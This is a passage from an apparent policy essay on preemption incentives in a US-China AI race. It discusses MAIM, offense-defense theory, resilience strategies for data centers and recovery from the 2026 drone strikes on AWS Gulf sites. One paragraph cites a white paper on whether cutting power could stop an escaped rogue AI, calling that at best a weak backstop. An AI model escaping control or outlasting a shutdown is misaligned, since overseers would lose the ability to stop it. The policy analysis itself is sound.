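| Ordinary | 70% | −20 | 80% | 25% |

With b at −95, a 5 percent chance of attack leads nobody to strike. Even reckless leaders would strike only if they thought the chance was at least 33 percent, so it stays at 5 percent. With b at −40, the threshold for reckless leaders falls to 4 percent, and they strike. This raises the chance of attack to 15 percent, which is enough for uneasy leaders to strike as well. The chance then reaches 30 percent, which exceeds the threshold for ordinary leaders, so they also strike. Both governments may have ordinary leaders who would much prefer peace, but each attacks because the other might be more nervous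 and strike.

Real leaders may not reason through so many steps, and a telephone call could interrupt the process at any step. But the example shows that a secure force both makes each government patient and stops one government's worry from becoming a reason for the other to worry.

### A rivalry over AI on a hair trigger

Soon after the MAIM proposal appeared, RAND Corporation analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) applied this worry to AI in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that governments would find it very hard to tell when a rival's AI had reached the critical point. They expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia," with ample room for misperception. They wrote that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

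The argument rests on the lack of a clear threshold. Satellites and radar can detect a missile launch, but an AI project could go from useful to dangerous without any visible event, and the people running it might not agree on when that happened. A government that intends to strike only at the last safe moment has to guess when that is. If it guesses late, it may lose the chance, so a cautious planner will prefer to guess early. The rival knows this and has to allow for an attack long before its own engineers think they have built anything threatening.

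Ordinary faults can make the problem worse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is preparing an attack. The government's largest training run has a 20 percent chance of failing in a given week because of bugs and broken chips, and a 60 percent chance if the rival has begun to interfere with it. If the run fails this week, the government should raise its estimate to 25 percent, and if it fails again next week, to 50 percent. A government with a threshold of 25 percent would now strike, though both failures may have been ordinary faults, while one with a threshold of 80 percent would not act until the run had failed four weeks in a row. These figures are also invented, and they treat the failures as independent, but they show why a low threshold is dangerous when the warning signs are poor.

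Spying may not resolve a government's uncertainty about its rival. Jervis thought that states could partly escape the security dilemma when they could tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. He called the situation "doubly dangerous" when they cannot and attack has the advantage. AI seems to fit that description fairly well. An intruder who is only measuring a rival's progress needs much the same access as one who means to corrupt the training run. Ordinary AI work and intelligence recursion also look alike from outside. Governments can therefore interpret the same evidence as reassuring or frightening, and in a crisis they have more reason to choose the frightening interpretation.

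However, the RAND criticism has an internal difficulty. Looking back on the commentary, Mazarr says the threat behind MAIM isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If so, a first strike would accomplish little. In the formula, b would be close to s, and the threshold would be high. Governments would then seem to have little reason to stay ready to strike at short notice.

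The two claims are compatible if leaders overestimate what a strike can do, as they did in 1914. The danger then depends on that mistake, and may also depend on how leaders think AI will develop. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. He believes that neither Washington nor Beijing currently fears such a moment. He thinks the temptation to strike would become serious if a single, profound threshold did appear, or if leaders came to believe in one. His proposal relies on mutual restraint and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor a more resilient AI ecosystem.

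The nuclear numbers may also be a poor fit because they score being struck first at −100, which makes sense if the blow destroys a country. Losing a data center is a much smaller disaster. Jervis quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation" to explain why states can usually be less jumpy than people. If being struck while waiting scores −30 and striking back at the same time scores −25, with f still at −20, the threshold is 80 percent again. The hair trigger therefore requires both fragile sites and leaders who think that losing them would be close to fatal, presumably because the rival would go on to win the race.

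MAIM's supporters could respond that their escalation ladder starts with quiet sabotage of a single project, and that a government that expects nothing worse has little to gain by striking first. But the ladder ends with threats of general war. If leaders think an early step will lead to the last one, they will judge the early step by what they expect to follow.

### Whether anyone can measure the balance

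The theory has always had critics in political science. Jack Levy argued in 1984 that scholars had defined the offense-defense balance in so many ways that the idea was too vague to be very useful. Some meant the ease of taking territory, while others meant the characteristics of particular weapons or the incentive to strike first, and the theory is hard to disprove if its supporters can switch between these meanings.

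Jervis's article has some evidence for the complaint. The first studies of the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors suggested that cheap missiles had given the advantage back to the defense, because they could destroy expensive tanks and aircraft. Further study cast doubt on this, and Jervis concluded that he couldn't make a firm judgment. He also noted that European leaders had misjudged the balance between offense and defense before both world wars. Governments are unlikely to judge it well before a war if experts struggle to do so afterward.

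Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann tried to meet this objection in 1998 by defining the balance more narrowly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a country has spent $10 billion on its defenses and an invader would need $30 billion of forces to overcome them, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio is better for the defender. Military planners already make estimates of this kind. Van Evera offers similar measures, including the advantage in resources that an aggressor needs for a given chance of success, but he also includes alliances and other diplomatic factors in the balance, which makes it harder to calculate.

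A cost ratio works reasonably well for tanks and fortifications, which armies can count and test, but it would be much harder to work out for a cyberattack on a data center. Getting in might cost a few thousand dollars if someone has found a suitable flaw and an almost unlimited amount if nobody has, and the defender doesn't know which is true. Two governments' honest estimates for the same site could therefore differ by a factor of a thousand.

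Keir Lieber raised a different objection in 2000. He examined how technologies such as railways and tanks had affected war and concluded that the technological balance was a poor guide both to what happened on the battlefield and to governments' decisions to fight. Van Evera's emphasis on perception partly answers this objection, since leaders who misjudge a technology will act on their misjudgment. But historians often infer what leaders believed from what they did, which makes the argument circular unless they have independent evidence of the belief, such as war plans or private letters. There is very little such evidence for AI, and Mazarr's reading of it suggests that leaders do not yet hold the dangerous belief.

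Recent formal work gives the theory some support at the extremes. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, built a model in which two sides have fixed quantities of arms, extended it to let them choose their arms over an unlimited series of rounds, and then treated war itself as a series of operations. Moving from an extreme defensive advantage to an extreme offensive one ends the model's peaceful equilibrium. However, most real cases, probably including AI, lie somewhere between these extremes.

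### Why frightened governments may still hold back

James Fearon argued in a 1995 conference paper that easy conquest might make leaders more careful, because war would then carry a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers in history have argued for caution on those grounds. His point is fair for the governments he studied, but the historical record may understate this kind of caution, since a government that stays out of a war for this reason leaves less evidence than one that starts a war.

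Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, also complained that writers who invoke preemption have not really explained why war happens. Because war is costly, two governments should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. To explain war, a first-strike advantage must be large enough to rule out every such settlement, and Fearon showed how large that is.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Each has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it if it attacks first, and fighting would cost each side 10. By attacking first, either state can expect 70 minus 10, or 60. Neither will keep to a settlement that gives it less than 60, and 100 cannot be divided into two shares of 60, so peace fails even though it would save both sides the cost of war. If fighting costs each side 50 instead, attacking first is worth only 20, and a wide range of settlements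 will hold. In general, the advantage of striking first rules out a settlement only if the increase in a state's chance of winning from attacking first rather than second, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war.

A war between nuclear powers could do enormous harm, which is probably the best theoretical reason to think that exposed data centers alone will not start one. A first strike could offer a large advantage in the AI race and still be a terrible choice if it carried a serious risk of nuclear retaliation. The argument is weaker for sabotage that is unlikely to lead to war, because the attacker risks much less.

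Dan Reiter objected in 1995 that preemptive wars are rare, and he counted only three. Europe's history before 1914 gives him some support. The great powers had gone through several earlier crises without fighting. If attack had seemed to offer such an advantage, one of those crises should have ended in war, and Jervis admits that the theory cannot easily explain why none did.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that between 19 and 33 percent of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars were preemptive or preventive, with 29 percent as the best estimate. The share was 15 to 18 percent in 1815–1900 and rose to 30 to 39 percent after 1945. This larger count does not contradict Reiter's, because it includes preventive wars as well as preemptive ones. If Reiter's count is about right, most of these wars were preventive, and fear of surprise attack has rarely caused war.

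Political damage from striking first is one likely reason. On the morning of October 6, 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Her chief of staff wanted to bomb first, but she refused, partly because she feared Israel would lose American support if it appeared to have started the war. In the formula, a government with this worry gives striking alone a lower score, which raises its threshold.

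Defenders of the theory can answer that preemptive wars are rare partly because governments have tried to prevent them. The United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily on submarines and protected missiles to remove the temptation to strike first, so we can infer little from the lack of a preemptive nuclear war about what would have happened if they had stayed with exposed bombers. Even a rare cause of war can also deserve a great deal of attention, since one of Reiter's three cases, the First World War, killed millions of people.

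His count may also be less informative about AI than about armies, because it leaves out attacks short of war. A government that secretly disables a cooling system might never have to explain itself to allies or the public. If secrecy reduces the loss from a false alarm from 20 to 5, with b at −40 and s at −100, the threshold drops from 25 percent to about 8 percent. But if the secret attack does little to protect the attacker, so that b is −95, the threshold is 50 percent. Secret sabotage is most tempting when its planners expect to escape blame and do enough damage to weaken the rival's attack.

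## The case for protecting compute instead of leaving it exposed

If exposed data centers tempt governments to strike first, the obvious remedy is to protect them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a hair-trigger balance in 2025, and Mueller and Mazarr have since worked on separate plans for avoiding one. Both plans resemble Wohlstetter's answer to exposed bombers. A country that can absorb an attack doesn't have to act on its worst fears, and its rival gains little by attacking.

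### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. The first is a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programs. The two countries would also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that nobody concludes it means to subjugate other countries. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, but he treats the promises as a base for later agreements.

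Game theory supports his caution. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, played only once, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. A bare promise would not change the payoffs in such a game. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who meet again can punish cheating and often learn to cooperate. Cooperation becomes more plausible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its developers intend.

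Protection does change the attacker's incentives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker loses 10 from sabotage, counting money, damaged relations and the risk of reprisal, and gains 40 if it works. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 25 percent. If better defenses lower that chance from 80 percent to 20, a promise not to attack becomes easy to keep. But if success would decide who dominates the world and is worth 400, the defenses have to keep the chance of success below 2.5 percent to remove the incentive, which would be hard at a large industrial site. Protection therefore works best if Mazarr is right that AI will not produce a single decisive moment.

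The second element is intelligence. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere, including which capabilities are advancing fastest. He also wants systems that can detect misuse or loss of control and trace attacks to their source. The third element is continued investment, both in AI models and in the economy's ability to use them, because a country that keeps up has less reason to do something desperate.

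Mazarr considers the fourth element, resilience, the most important. For data centers, it means dispersing and concealing parts of the AI infrastructure, defending them against physical and cyber attack, hardening them and keeping spare capacity. For the rest of society, it means much better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery and practice in running essential services when some systems have failed. Mazarr expects a long series of separate shocks, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, and attacks on a rival's data centers would not prevent them. A July 2026 RAND analysis adds that if damaging AI incidents become more common, a country that can manage them could gain a competitive advantage.

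Mazarr also proposes resilience as a substitute for guaranteed retaliation, which kept the peace during the Cold War and which he accuses MAIM of inverting. He concedes that both superpowers sometimes tried to escape MAD and explored nuclear systems suited to a first strike, but he thinks their political leaders always recognized that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

The charge is fair as a matter of history, but Mazarr's analogy is imperfect too. A data center that survives an attack lets its owner continue developing AI, but its survival doesn't punish the attacker. He relies instead on an ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools," many of which would have nothing to do with data centers. His plan therefore combines deterrence by denial, which protected compute would provide, with ordinary retaliation.

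### AGI Rideout

In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. Forces that can do this don't have to launch on a warning that may be false. Frelinger and Mueller apply the term to a strategy for the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They worry about a race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

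Frelinger and Mueller's strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI ecosystem resilient enough to deter attacks and keep technological progress going, and it would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, which may change quickly and encourage aggression. They want to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible. They do not present the strategy as a way to win the AI race or slow it down.

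*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review of the strategy, describes the proposed measures in more detail, including hardening, dispersal, redundancy and protection for personnel. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would help the government develop countermeasures quickly, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would monitor foreign programs. According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller call the strategy relatively low-cost.

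The reviewer also describes their case against sprinting for AGI. A sprint makes sense only if the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack in the meantime, the advantage lasts, and society can cope with the disruption. Each assumption may be plausible, but if each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent.

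Frelinger and Mueller say they took inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. The most relevant is presumably the replacement of exposed bombers with missile submarines and protected silos. The work on countermeasures resembles the Cold War effort to counter each new enemy weapon before it could upset the balance.

Mueller considers how to prevent attacks on AGI projects in a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A government can protect the project so that attacks seem likely to fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or offer rivals reassurance and rewards. Punishment is least useful against limited or deniable attacks, because the threat is hard to believe and the victim may not know whom to punish. This helps explain why a country with nuclear weapons might still want to protect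 its data centers, since few governments would believe a threat of nuclear war over a damaged cooling system.

In the same volume, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block its retaliation. The task would be extremely complex and impossible to test realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and deliver its weapons by other means. If he is right, even a country that lost the AI race badly could still deter an invasion. But Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A protected data center calms a crisis only if both governments believe it would survive.

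The most serious objection in *Analytical Evaluation Report* is that riding out an attack may only postpone defeat. If a rival's AI starts improving itself at machine speed, a country could keep all its data centers and still fall further behind every month. Countermeasures help only if engineers can develop them as fast as the rival invents new weapons. Frelinger and Mueller can answer that the benefits of AGI may spread slowly and followers may catch up, but their strategy is much weaker if neither happens.

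### How protection can look like preparation for a breakout

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They think a government that hardens its project while refusing transparency and ignoring limited sabotage will give other states ample evidence of hostile intentions. They expect an opaque, heavily hardened race to cause panic. The anonymous reviewer of Rideout similarly warns that Beijing might see American hardening as preparation for a technological monopoly, even if Washington meant it defensively.

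Such suspicions would be reasonable. A government planning a breakout would want protected data centers before it began, but a government that only feared attack would build them too. How much hardening should raise a rival's suspicion depends on how common it is among peaceful governments. Suppose the rival initially sees a 10 percent chance that a government is planning a breakout. If 90 percent of governments planning one would harden their sites, but only 30 percent of peaceful governments would, seeing construction should raise that estimate to 25 percent. If 80 percent of peaceful governments would harden theirs, it should rise only to about 11 percent. A country that routinely protects all its important data centers therefore causes less alarm than one that suddenly buries a single secret project.

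Construction also gives rivals a deadline for attacking. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the site's owner ever made a successful bid for dominance, and would lose 30 by attacking the site. While the site is exposed, an attack has a 90 percent chance of preventing the bid. The rival should wait, because it can attack later if its fears prove correct. Now suppose that burying the site will cut the chance of success to 20 percent. Attacking the finished site would avoid an expected loss of at most 20, which is less than the 30 lost by attacking, so the rival has to decide during construction. If it attacks early, it loses 30 and still has a 10 percent chance of failing to prevent the bid. If it waits, it risks the full loss of 100. On these invented figures, it should attack if it thinks the chance of a bid is above one in three.

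The best argument for restraint in protecting compute is probably that a frightened rival can wait while a site is exposed, but a half-built bunker forces it to choose between attacking now and losing the chance. Israel faced a similar choice when Iran put uranium centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow. In 2012 the Israeli defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" in which an Israeli attack could no longer stop its nuclear program. Israel did not attack that year, so a country that may soon lose its chance to attack does not always go to war. But the bunker did not rule out a later attack, and the United States bombed Fordow in June 2025.

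Dispersal can make the deadline less sharp. If a country adds spare sites one at a time, it becomes safer gradually instead of on a single day, and an attack on any one site accomplishes less. The country would also have to avoid putting its most advanced work in one place, which may be difficult if training depends on a single huge cluster of chips.

Protection takes time and money whether or not anyone attacks. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), Larry Hall, who owns a bunker business in Kansas, gave a more optimistic estimate for underground sites than Hendrycks and colleagues. He said one would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. Construction in the United States would cost over $2,000 per square foot, about twice the price of a new above-ground building. An underground shelter the size of a Manhattan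 block might cost $200 million before adding power, cooling or servers.

Hall has a reason to make bunkers sound practical, and most of his clients want smaller facilities than that. Even so, judging by his figures, concrete would be a minor expense for a company buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. Spare capacity could cost far more. A country that spent $1 trillion on compute and bought a reserve a quarter that size would pay another $250 billion. The reserve could recover some of that cost by doing useful work in peacetime, but the owner would lose that work whenever it needed the reserve. Delay may be even more harmful, because if a protected site opens two years late, its owner could lose the lead it was trying to protect.

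Leaving data centers exposed is also risky, because a superpower rival isn't the only possible attacker. Jones reports that drones hit several Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for the American and Israeli attack on Iran. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* cites a Reuters report that a Ukrainian drone strike in October started a fire and suspended operations at a Yandex site in Russia that housed two AI supercomputers. These attacks took place in wars that did not start over AI. An understanding between Washington and Beijing to leave data centers lightly protected would not restrain countries outside it.

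### The parallel with the ABM Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues defend restraint in protecting compute by pointing to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It allowed each country two areas defended by interceptor missiles, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The treaty's supporters wanted cities to stay exposed so that the threat of retaliation would still deter attacks, and they feared that a country facing a missile shield would build more missiles to get through it. The similar argument for AI is that a state with well-protected compute could bid for dominance without much fear of sabotage, so everyone is safer if compute stays exposed.

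The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to protect their weapons. They could defend missile silos with interceptors, and the treaty did not restrict strengthening the silos themselves. When each country could keep only one defended area, the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, while the Soviet Union chose Moscow.

The limits were mainly meant to keep populations exposed, not weapons, so they support leaving compute exposed only if a compute site is like a city. If the site is a means of retaliation, protecting it is more like strengthening a missile silo, which generally makes a first strike less attractive. Some sites may play both roles, such as a data center that runs hospital software and also controls weapons. A concrete roof would protect both functions. Which role matters more depends partly on whether the site's owner could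 still retaliate without it.

A project to build superintelligence fits neither comparison well. A silo protects a weapon that already exists, and each superpower could roughly calculate what the other's missiles would do. A protected AI project might produce something that makes existing retaliatory forces useless. Hendrycks and Khoja fear this outcome, and the case for silos doesn't address it. But if Fearon is right about nuclear retaliation, there is much less to fear from a protected project.

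The ABM Treaty also worked because each country could check on the other. Satellites could count launchers and large radars, and the treaty banned deliberate concealment that would interfere with this. Governments could monitor a limit on underground data centers or air defenses in a similar way. A limit on cybersecurity would be nearly impossible to verify because satellites can't observe how well software is secured. It would also be dangerous, because a software flaw left open for a rival's intelligence agency is also open to any criminal group that finds it, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists. An agreement modeled on the ABM Treaty could limit underground data centers and air defenses, but it should not restrict software security.

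### Security that keeps out spies as well as saboteurs

Researchers disagree about whether developers could keep out a superpower's hackers. Hendrycks thinks adequate security is many years away, while RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that engineers could build one kind of secure facility now, using proven technology. The design aims to meet Security Level 5, a standard meant to withstand the most advanced state attackers. It divides the facility's computer systems into strictly separated parts. Some of the links between them are data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most sensitive components are designed to do what they intended.

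RAND recommends detailed design work and prototypes, so its claim that the facility is feasible still needs a practical test. The facility is also meant for inference, which means running a model after training. It would have little connection to the outside world, fixed software and tight limits on who could enter. Researchers who train new models change their software constantly and move large amounts of data, so these restrictions would slow training much more than inference. The design is a good answer to the claim that nobody can protect a finished model, but it does not show that a developer could protect an attempt to build superintelligence without losing its lead.

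If the design works, it will also cut off a source of information that rivals may depend on, because hackers who cannot get in to corrupt a model also cannot get in to find out how capable it is. Under MAIM, poor security keeps projects visible as well as vulnerable, and a government that can see a rival's progress has less need to assume the worst. Better security could extend the period of uncertainty before AGI. Sarah Kreps argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the greatest danger lies in a long period of such uncertainty, when governments may misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions.

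In Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. These aims conflict, because if China adopted the same policy, each government would be trying to defeat the intelligence gathering that is supposed to reassure the other. *Analytical Evaluation Report* identifies a similar problem in Rideout. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that governments could tell when a rival was close to AGI, yet they want a new intelligence center to spot dangerous uses of AI early. The two positions are compatible if a weapon under test is easier to detect than a change in a model's abilities, which seems plausible for missiles and drones but not for cyberweapons.

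Concealment is the part of resilience most likely to frighten a rival, and a country can do without much of it. It could announce where its protected sites are, keep spare capacity in the open and let inspectors see what the sites are used for, while keeping model weights secret. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware. A rival could then be more confident that a well-protected commercial data center was not a secret weapons project. But inspectors could learn commercial and military secrets, or plant the means of a later attack.

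### Evidence for hardening and for restraint

A rival's reaction to the first protected sites would be the most useful evidence. If China responded to American hardening by protecting its own data centers, both sides would be following the path the superpowers took with submarines and silos. If it responded by increasing its intrusions or threatening the construction site, that would support restraint. The effect on inspections would also be informative, because governments that feel safer may be more willing to admit inspectors, as Van Evera's theory would predict, or may decide they no longer need to bargain.

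Hardening would also look much safer if developers could secure a working training site in a few months, with little loss of performance, than if they needed years and had to abandon work in progress. Having a government team of skilled hackers test the RAND design would help settle part of the security dispute, though a similar test at a training site would be more relevant.

The pace of AI progress could matter more than all of this. If the leading countries keep catching up with each other, as Mazarr expects, data centers that survive an attack will still be valuable, and protecting them gives governments time to think. But if one country begins fully autonomous AI research and its lead grows every month, its rivals will care less about whether their own data centers can survive and more about being able to stop that project. Every improvement in the project's defenses will then give them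 a reason to act sooner.

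## How easily large compute sites can be put out of action

Everyone in the dispute assumes that a determined state can disable a large data center. They say much less about how long it would stay disabled. A weekend power cut and a fire that ruins the chips would both disable a site, but the fire would delay a rival's AI project far more. The length of that delay would still depend on what other computers the rival has.

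### How much compute sits in one place

Epoch AI, a research organization that follows the AI industry, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and other evidence. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. Its latest figures put these five American sites at the top:

| Site | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
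|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |

In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. Epoch expects about one power estimate in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the power figures.

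*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a paper from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, models how countries turn compute into national power. In its diagram of causes and effects, each country adds chips, electricity, water and trained staff while trying to deprive its rival of them. A supplement lists eleven large sites, using Epoch data from early 2026. Together they had about 3 million H100 equivalents, twice what Colossus 2 alone has now. Each had cost between $6 billion and $24 billion and, judging by typical server layouts, had at most 600,000 square feet of floor space, about ten American football fields.

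Large compute sites concentrate a great deal of money in a small area. But Clancy and Naugle infer the vulnerability of such sites from the war with Iran, and they do not estimate how long a damaged site would take to recover.

Even the largest sites hold a small part of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total in operation at about 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and expected it to roughly triple in 2026. If it does, Colossus 2 will have about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026, and the five largest sites about 10 percent. Their share of American capacity must be higher, about 13 percent if we assume for illustration that the United States has three-quarters of the world total. The largest site's share isn't shrinking, because the record for computing power at one site has grown slightly faster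 than the world total, doubling every seven months since August 2024 according to Epoch AI.

A single company's compute is much more concentrated. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had perhaps a million H100 equivalents or somewhat more, about half of them at New Carlisle. The company then called xAI had about 550,000 of its 600,000 to 700,000 at two sites in Memphis. OpenAI had spread its 1.7 million more widely, with about 15 percent at Abilene. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of the older Memphis site and part of the newer one, Colossus 2, to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. An attack on Memphis would now hurt both companies. But if competitors can rent each other's chips, a company that loses a site may be able to rent replacements.

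### The attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The best evidence on recovery comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division of Amazon that rents computers to other companies. On March 1, 2026, what AWS called "objects" hit one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power supply and the generators while it fought the blaze, 404 Media reported. The next day AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had landed close enough to damage a site in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks.

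AWS, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the damage included broken structures, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments. Reuters, cited in The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, reported that no military action was previously known to have disrupted a major American technology company's data center.

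When AWS opened its UAE region, it divided the region into three "availability zones," isolated groups of data centers in separate places, so that customers could keep running if one zone failed. The strikes affected more than one zone at once, a larger failure than Amazon had planned for.

AWS's recovery estimates for Bahrain grew longer during March and April. On March 2 it expected restoring power and connections to take at least a day, according to a copy of its status page in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Drone activity disrupted the region again later that month, and in April the whole region went offline after losing a second zone. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported that at the end of April AWS expected restoring operations in Bahrain and the UAE to take several months. In *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud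 region recovery to take several months* (2026), Khaleej Times counted 37 services in the UAE that AWS still listed as disrupted.

On September 15 AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the worst-hit UAE zone. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company was replacing equipment in the UAE and would give an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

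AWS began urging customers to move out of its Bahrain region after the first damage there, and most had done so before the region went offline in April. Those who hadn't moved had few options. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from a database company that uses AWS, warned that customers could not recover data held only in Bahrain.

About a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among the American companies it considered military targets in the Gulf. It then threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center for OpenAI. Clancy and Naugle note that Iran did not carry out these threats. Stargate UAE was still under construction, and Epoch did not expect it to have any working AI chips until December 2026. The UAE government has since been revising its plans for a major AI project and considering dispersed, underground and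 blast-resistant facilities, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

Iran, a country far weaker than the United States, kept several modern data centers in the Gulf out of service for more than six months. This supports the view that such buildings are fragile, but it is a poor guide to how fast an AI developer could recover. Amazon had already moved most of its customers and had little reason to rush expensive equipment back into a war zone. Tom's Hardware described the spring truce as uneasy, with new strikes possible. A government that thought its survival depended on a data center would spend more and take greater risks to reopen it. The Gulf sites were also within range of Iranian drones, whereas a foreign power would need much longer-range weapons or local agents to hit a data center in Tennessee.

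### Interruption, destruction and delay

An interruption delays a project by the time its site is down, plus the time needed to redo any work done since engineers last saved the model's weights. Clancy and Naugle calculate that the median training time in 2025 was 1,572 hours, or about 65 days, among the 13 notable models with known times. If an attacker shut the site for a week after every 30 days of work, a 65-day run would still finish, but it would take 79 days plus the time to redo unsaved work.

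Cutting off a site's electricity, which Hendrycks thought would generally be enough, may not interrupt its work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, examines whether the American government could stop an escaped AI by cutting its power. It cites two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power, and calls cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop." Many of the obstacles it describes are legal and would not constrain a foreign saboteur, but a saboteur would still have to deal with the backup generators.

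Backup generators need fuel, and a company may not have bought enough of them to run a gigawatt of training chips. They are also on the same site as the chips, so an emergency there can stop both, as happened when the fire department turned off Amazon's generators. If the equipment is intact, the site should restart within hours or days of getting its power back. A site could be idle for a year or more if it has to wait for a large transformer from a factory with a long backlog, though a company with another site under construction might borrow one from there.

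Destroying the chips does more lasting harm, but perhaps less than one would expect from their price. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100 equivalents sold. Manufacturers must therefore have sold about 13 million that year, and would sell about 40 million in 2026 if the stock tripled again. At that rate, they would need about two weeks to make as much computing power as Colossus 2 contains.

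Other customers have already ordered the chips a ruined site would need, so its owner would have to outbid them or have its government move it to the front of the line. Once the chips arrive, installation is fairly quick. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that it took about three months to turn delivered hardware into capacity that earned revenue, and by late that year it needed only weeks. An owner with first claim on new chips might recover in two or three months if the building, power and cooling are intact. If nothing is left standing, recovery would probably take about as long as building from scratch, which takes under two years for the largest sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A country that cannot freely buy the best chips would take longer in either case.

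How far the loss delays the project depends on how much compute the developer has elsewhere and how fast it is adding more. If its compute normally grows g times a year and it loses a share s, its computing power falls back to where it was this many years earlier:

**setback = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)**

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, a developer that loses half its computing power is set back six months. The setback shrinks as the chips the developer had already planned to add arrive. A company that planned to grow from 1 million H100 equivalents to 4 million in a year, but lost 500,000 at the start, would finish the year with 3.5 million, about five weeks behind schedule.

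| Share of compute lost | Roughly comparable loss at the end of 2025 | Setback at once | Setback a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | OpenAI without Abilene | 6 weeks | 10 days |
| 50% | Anthropic without New Carlisle | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 85% | xAI without either Memphis site | 16 months | 9 weeks |

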